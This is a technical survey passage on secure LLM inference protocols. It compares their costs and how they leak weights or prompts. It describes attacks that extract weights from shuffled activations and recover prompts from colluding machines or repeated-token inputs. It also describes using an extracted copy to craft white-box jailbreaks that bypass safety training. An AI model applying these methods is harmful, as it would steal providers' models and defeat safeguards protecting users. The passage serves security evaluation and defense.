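Other systems have become vulnerable by reusing secrets to save time. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked systems that run a model on the user's own device. The device's graphics processor holds the weights in a secret order, and a trusted execution environment masks the activations before passing them on. Making a mask from scratch requires a slow multiplication by the weights, so designers precompute a few masks and combine them in random proportions.

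The combinations change every time but stay within a small part of the space. In three dimensions, for example, all combinations of two masks lie in one plane. After enough observations, an attacker can find that plane and look only at the direction perpendicular to it, where the masks hide nothing. Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secret orders and the weights. Recovering one layer's secrets in Llama-3 8B took about six minutes, and they report that the attack works on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

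*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that protects stored keys and values by shuffling their rows and applying a secret rotation. The order of the rows changes, but the rotation stays the same. An attacker can submit a prompt that repeats one token, which makes all the rows identical, so shuffling has no effect. The attacker can then undo the rotation and work out which tokens each block of a protected prompt contains. The attack recovers prompts rather than weights, but it shows why a rotation for LayerNorm would have to be new every time.

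### Splitting the prompt among machines

*Hidden No More* proposed Cascade as a defense against prompt recovery. Cascade gives each machine only some of a prompt's tokens (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, *Cascade*). The machines process their own tokens and send parts of the queries, keys and values to a second group of machines, which compute attention.

The defense leaves gaps in the sequence of tokens whose activations each machine sees. Suppose three machines split a ten-token prompt, and the first has the activations of tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. To use the vocabulary-matching attack on token 7, it has to guess tokens 3 to 7 together. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that is about 10^27 combinations. Testing them all would take over 30 billion years, even at a billion per second.

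This protection depends on the machines not pooling their data. If the second machine has tokens 3, 4, 9 and 10 and shares them with the first, the two only need to guess tokens 5 to 7. At the same speed, the search takes about six months. Thomas and colleagues do not claim provable security, and rely on known attacks failing when the gaps are large enough.

Cascade is fast because it uses almost no cryptography. For a 128-token input to BERT-Base, it took 0.74 seconds when split eight ways across 18 machines, compared with 0.09 seconds for ordinary inference and 33.9 seconds for Puma. It sent 76 MB of data, compared with Puma's 10.8 GB.

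Cascade does not protect the weights. It is meant for models with openly available weights, and its machines apply those weights directly. A company that wants to hide its model from clients would gain nothing by giving it to a group of outside machines.

### Hiding every activation

Full-model encryption hides the activations that both attacks depend on. It also avoids the "non-standard security assumption" that Zheng and colleagues name as PermLLM's main limitation. But it remains much slower, and the final answers still reveal something about the model. *SecDTD* suggests adding differential privacy to reduce this leak.

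*DegreeSpar* (2026) speeds up secure transformers by skipping some computations, but warns that the number or position of the remaining computations could leak information if either depends on the input.

Most fully encrypted protocols also assume a semi-honest client. SEEK showed that a client that alters its shares can extract weights even when it never sees an activation. MUSE prevents this, but *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu) reports that MUSE takes about 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it builds on. CRISP, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, aims to provide such protection with less computation and communication.

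CRISP tags each hidden value x with μx, where μ is a secret number the server picks. If μ is 7, the value 5 has the tag 35. A client that changes the 5 to a 6 would need to change the tag to 42, but it doesn't know μ and holds only shares of the numbers. The server checks all the tags together at the end and withholds the final result if they don't match.

Computing a tag for every value would normally double the work in the linear layers. CRISP uses CKKS, which can encrypt complex numbers. It puts the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, so one multiplication by the weights processes both. For ReLU, CRISP uses function secret sharing, which takes one round of online communication.

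Fang and colleagues compared CRISP with SIMC, an earlier protocol that also protects against malicious clients, on a seven-layer image network:

| | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 32.8 s, 4,063 MB | 16.4 s, 78 MB |
| Online inference | 34.5 s, 2,244 MB | 22.4 s, 136 MB |

Accuracy was 81.56%, compared with 81.61% without encryption. The comparison with SIMC doesn't show how much overhead the tags add to a semi-honest protocol, since SIMC also uses tags. Fang and colleagues tested only two small image networks and leave more complex models to future work. A transformer would also need secure versions of softmax, GELU and LayerNorm with tags.

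Fang and colleagues also found that SIMC could expose the inputs and outputs of its nonlinear layers if someone reused its encrypted circuits to save time. They recovered a layer's weights by linear regression, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. Tags wouldn't have prevented this attack, because it doesn't require the client to change anything. For the same reason, adding tags to a shuffling protocol could stop a client from sending invented activations but wouldn't stop the alignment attack.

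### How the defenses compare

The costs below come from different models, networks and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Design | What the client sees | Assumption | Known attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible activations, no shuffling | Inputs and outputs of linear layers | The client makes too few queries | Solving a linear system | Lowest |
| Shuffling with random truncation error | The same values in a new order each time | The client can't match entries between queries | Alignment, by Li and colleagues | Three messages per nonlinear layer in PermLLM |
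| Shuffling with added noise | Noisy, shuffled values | Noise prevents matching but leaves the answers usable | Model identification on image networks; alignment untested | Lower accuracy, unmeasured for transformers |
| Shuffling with exact truncation | Identical values, reordered, when a prompt repeats | Nothing else causes small variations | None tested; slightly different prompts might work | At least 12.6 MB more per layer of width 4,096 |
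| Shuffling with private LayerNorm | Shuffled inputs to softmax and GELU | Combined weight matrices aren't enough for a copy | None tested | Many more rounds; no published timing |
| SAFHIRE | Shuffled outputs for inputs it chooses | The client can't query the same column twice | Chosen queries, by Kim and Lee | One exchange per linear layer; up to 7.6 times faster than Orion |
| Cascade | The result; outside machines see the weights and parts of the prompt | The machines don't collude | Prompt recovery if they do; weights unprotected | About 8 times ordinary inference on BERT-Base |
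| Full-model encryption, semi-honest client | The final output | The client follows the protocol | Altered shares in some protocols; extraction from outputs | Very roughly 10 times PermLLM, or more |
| CRISP | The final output | The server is semi-honest and the encryption is secure | Extraction from outputs | 22 s online for a seven-layer image network; no transformer tested |

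## What the leakage means for deployed models

The two weight-extraction attacks matter where a server with secret weights lets its clients see intermediate activations. Among publicly documented systems, the largest commercial services don't do this, but an open-source library does. Neither Li and colleagues (ACL 2026) nor Kim and Lee attacked a live service.

### Who is exposed

ChatGPT does not use linear-only encryption. Yuan and colleagues cite it as a typical service in which the model's owner receives the user's text in readable form and returns only the answer, so the user loses privacy but never sees an activation. Other large chatbots appear to work the same way, although a provider could run a private deployment without announcing it.

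Apple protects prompts with hardware instead. Its Private Cloud Compute runs models on Apple's own chips under a hardened operating system, and Apple claims that nobody but the user can read the data, not even Apple's staff. This design also doesn't reveal activations to the client.

STIP is the clearest case of shuffling in production. Yuan and colleagues ran it for three months on their own 70-billion-parameter model, in a chatbot that answers questions about private documents. The chatbot processed more than 100 million tokens at about 105 milliseconds each, 12% slower than the same service without protection. STIP's code is open source, and collaborators have written a version for MindSpore, a framework that runs on Huawei's Ascend processors. The cloud company sees the shuffled activations and the users don't, so the weight attacks don't apply, but the users' prompts are at risk.

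Yuan and colleagues report no privacy incidents during the trial. This is weak evidence, because a cloud company that recovered prompts from activations would do so on its own machines, where neither the developer nor the users would notice. *Hidden No More* describes such an attack on models with open weights. STIP now multiplies each token's vector by a secret random number, but in the original transformer design the first LayerNorm cancels that number, leaving the activations only shuffled. A cloud company that posed as a user could then submit guesses and compare the resulting activations with a real user's, though this variant is untested.

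| System | Status | What the client sees | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Commercial service | Answers | The prompt, which the provider can read |
| Private Cloud Compute | Commercial service | Answers | The prompt, if Apple's hardware or software fails |
| STIP | Commercial chatbot | Transformed embeddings and the output | The prompt, from the cloud company |
| Concrete ML's hybrid mode | Open-source library | Unshuffled inputs and outputs of the server's layers | The weights of those layers |
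| PermLLM | Research system, tested on a public model | Shuffled activations | The weights, if they are secret |
| SAFHIRE | Research system, tested on image networks | Shuffled outputs for inputs it chooses | The weights |

### Concrete ML's advice to developers

In Concrete ML's hybrid mode, a developer chooses which parts of a model run on the server, and the client runs the rest. For each server part, the client rounds and encrypts the input, sends it, and decrypts the result. There is no shuffling step. Zama's documentation for this mode, *Hybrid models*, lists large language models among the supported types. In it, Zama warns developers who want to protect a model to "carefully choose the model parts to execute in the cloud", and adds that models generally become harder to steal as they get larger and deeper.

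The remark about size and depth applies to a model that clients can only query end to end. In a hybrid model, the difficulty of extraction depends on each part between two points that the client can see. If a developer puts 50 linear layers on the server as separate parts, the client can solve for each one separately, so the model's depth adds no protection.

The sample code on the same page puts one linear layer with ten inputs and ten outputs on the server and leaves the ReLU that follows to the client. A client could recover all 110 weights and biases with 11 queries (one of zeros and ten unit vectors), apart from 8-bit rounding errors. The sample is meant to demonstrate the syntax, not a secure split, but a developer who treated every linear layer this way would let clients extract the whole model.

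Running more of the model on the server gives more protection but takes longer. Zama's *Hybrid Large Language Models To Improve On-premise Deployments with Concrete ML* describes a model with one encrypted attention layer, which holds about 1% of the weights. Each token took 2.5 seconds, including 1 second of data transfer, compared with about 50 milliseconds when the client ran the whole model. Zama expected GPUs and smaller ciphertexts to reduce the delay. The client holds the other 99% of the weights, and Folkerts and Tsoutsos showed that a client can train a close imitation of a small hidden part.

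According to the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, Concrete ML's latest release as of June 2026 was version 1.9.0, which was about a year old. Recent releases have focused on fine-tuning language models with encrypted data, with demonstrations that use GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Anyone can download the original weights of those models, so the secret is the user's training data. A company that used the hybrid mode to hide its own valuable model would be much more exposed.

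### Why a partial leak is serious

Under linear-only encryption, one query exposes every layer. When GPT-2 processes a single token, a client that sees the input and output of every linear layer receives about 147,000 numbers from the 12 blocks, in addition to the final probabilities. Over the 49,152 queries that Li and colleagues used, the client receives about 7.2 billion numbers, or 85 for every weight in those blocks. Most of these numbers nearly duplicate others and add little information, but the total is large enough for the attack to work despite this redundancy.

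The leakage also builds up across queries, because the weights stay the same. A client can store everything it receives and analyze it years later, with methods that don't exist yet. A provider that switches to a safer protocol can't delete those records.

An old copy of a model may still closely match it after a minor update. Kim and Lee compared the column lengths of ResNet-50, an image network, before and after brief fine-tuning on 500 images. The distance between the two versions was 1.38, compared with 1,106 between two separately trained versions. The fine-tuning was very light, so a full retraining would change the model far more.

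The attacker doesn't need the neurons' original order or very accurate weights, since a few minutes of fine-tuning brought the perplexity of the extracted copies close to the originals'. Someone with a working copy can run it without paying the provider and without the provider's monitoring, query limits or server-side filters. They can also retrain it to remove restrictions that the provider built in.

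A copy can also help someone attack the original. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to find a harmful input by trial and error, but one who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses these calculations to search for an input that, for example, makes the model ignore its safety training. An input that works on the copy may also work on the original if the two are similar enough.

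Li and colleagues argue that their fine-tuned copies make white-box attacks possible, but they didn't develop an attack on a copy and try it on the original. A good test would compare attacks developed on a copy with attacks developed on a public model of the same family, since the latter sometimes work on other models. Only the additional successes from using the copy would count as a benefit of the extraction.

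For some models, an inaccurate copy may be of little use. Yuan and colleagues built two earlier services, a campus chatbot and an assistant for cars, by fine-tuning openly available models. Anyone can download the starting weights, so only the changes from fine-tuning are secret. If those changes are smaller than the extraction errors, which were often around 0.01 per weight, the extracted copy may be no closer to the private model than the public one is. The danger is greater for models trained from scratch.

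### How much an ordinary API reveals

Clients can learn something about a model's weights even when they see no activations. A language model's last layer turns an activation of d numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. There may be 50,000 scores, but they always form a weighted sum of the same d vectors. With d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, every list of scores might have the form

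a · (1, 0, 2, 1) + b · (0, 1, 1, 3),

where only a and b change from one prompt to the next. After a few prompts, the client can see that all the lists lie in one plane. It then knows that d is 2 and which plane the model uses, but not which two vectors in the plane are the real ones.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage, up to an unknown mixing of the d directions, and found that the models' activations had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. Zheng and colleagues shuffled PermLLM's final scores with the same kind of leak in mind.

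The last layer is a small part of a large model. It has about 31% of the weights in GPT-2, but only about 0.35% in a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and activations of 12,288 entries. The attack doesn't reach the earlier layers, which are the ones that linear-only encryption exposes.

Later work has recovered more from outputs alone, but under restrictive conditions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reviews attacks on networks that use ReLU. The attacker looks for inputs at which a hidden neuron switches on or off, since the slope of the model's output changes there in a way that reveals the neuron's weights. The efficient versions usually need outputs with 64-bit precision and work on relatively small or simple networks. Coqueret and others extended the approach to more complicated networks, but they also measured electromagnetic signals from the device to find out which neurons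 were active, which an ordinary customer of an online service couldn't do.

These attacks also need many more queries per parameter. Kim and Lee cite a 2020 attack that took between about 370,000 and 3 million queries on networks with 4,000 to 100,000 parameters. Li and colleagues used 49,152 queries for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The comparison is rough because the earlier attack recovers weights much more accurately, but it gives an idea of how much easier extraction becomes when the client sees activations.

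Encryption does little to protect a simple model. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory with a secret formula that calculates a patient's risk from four biomarkers. A hospital sends encrypted values and decrypts only the final score. The formula is linear, so five queries are enough to recover its four weights and bias with an error of about 10^−13. A deep transformer is safer because many nonlinear layers separate its input from its output. Linear-only encryption removes that protection by letting the client see the values between the layers.

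### Is one dollar realistic?

The one-dollar estimate by Li and colleagues uses the prices of an ordinary API. For GPT-2, it works out to about 0.002 cents per query. At ten tokens per query, counting both prompt and answer, that is about $2 per million tokens, a believable price for a small model without encryption. But an ordinary API doesn't return activations, and a service that does would also have to charge for the cryptography.

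Measurements by Zheng and colleagues allow a better estimate of the attack's cost. PermLLM takes 0.15 seconds to run a layer of GPT-2's width on a 1 Gbps network with a 10-millisecond delay. Twelve layers take 1.8 seconds, so 49,152 sequential queries take about 25 hours. The attack would cost one dollar only if the server cost about 4 cents an hour. At a more plausible $2 an hour, it would cost around $50 and generate about 59 GB of traffic.

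The same method, with 16 queries per entry of the widest activation, gives rough figures for larger models. Zheng and colleagues measured the 3 seconds per token for ChatGLM-6B, and the other times are estimates.

| Target | Queries | Time per query | Total time, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: width 768, 12 layers | 49,152 | 1.8 s | 25 hours |
| ChatGLM-6B: width 4,096, 28 layers | 262,144 | 3 s | 9 days |
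| GPT-3's size: width 12,288, 96 layers | 786,432 | 3 s | 27 days |
| The same, with a more realistic speed | 786,432 | 11.5 s | 105 days |

The 27-day figure is too low because it assumes that the largest model runs as fast as one with 6 billion parameters. The 105-day figure in the last row instead multiplies PermLLM's time for a layer of width 4,096 by 96 layers. This is still too low, since the real layers would be three times as wide. An attacker could shorten the wait by running many sessions at once, but would still pay for the server time. If a server large enough for such a model costs $50 an hour, 105 days would cost about $126,000. That is a lot for an individual but much less than the cost of training the model.

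Li and colleagues tested the attack on nothing larger than GPT-2, so it is far from certain to work at this scale. The widest activation in the largest model has 49,152 entries. If they follow a bell curve, about 10% would have a neighbor within one 18-bit unit, so many more would be misplaced. The client would also have to process about 300 GB of numbers to solve for one of the widest layers, which a well-equipped attacker could manage.

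PermLLM also hides the queries and keys, so a client that spent this long collecting data could still end up with an incomplete model. But the slowness of secure inference won't protect models for long, because every improvement that makes these protocols faster for honest users also makes the attack faster.

### What a provider should ask of a protocol

A provider whose weights are already public loses nothing by letting clients see activations, but a provider that keeps its weights secret should find out what the client sees, how many queries the security claim covers, and what the proof shows.

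The provider needs a list of every value the client receives, layer by layer, and of every value the client may choose. If the list includes both the inputs and outputs of a linear layer, the client may be able to solve for the weights, even if the values are shuffled. The list should also include the final outputs, since full probabilities reveal more than a single chosen token.

Checking the protocol against one known attack isn't enough. Kim and Lee identify three conditions for theirs: the client sees shuffled outputs of a linear layer, the noise is small enough to round away, and the client can choose the layer's input. They point out that any defense has to break at least one of these, which would stop their attack but not necessarily others. For example, PermLLM assumes the client can't choose a layer's input, which breaks the third condition, but the alignment attack needs only repeated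 prompts.

The query count should cover the whole time the model is in use and all customers who might cooperate. Suppose a protocol had a real differential privacy guarantee for its weights, with ε = 0.17 for each query. This would be strong protection against a client that made one query. Under the simplest rule for repeated queries, the values of ε add up, so after 49,152 queries the total is about 8,400. The guarantee then allows two models to produce results whose probabilities differ by a factor of e^8,400. Tighter rules give a total of around 1,700, but neither total offers any protection. SAFHIRE's theorem gives no such guarantee for weights, because it concerns inputs.

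A proof of weight secrecy should include a simulator for everything the client sees, as the proofs for full-model encryption do. The provider should also check whether the proof covers clients that break the protocol, whether it assumes that two companies don't share data, and whether it matches the software as built. PermLLM's floating-point masks, for example, leak a little information that whole-number shares would not. Counting the possible orders or listing older attacks that failed doesn't answer any of these questions.
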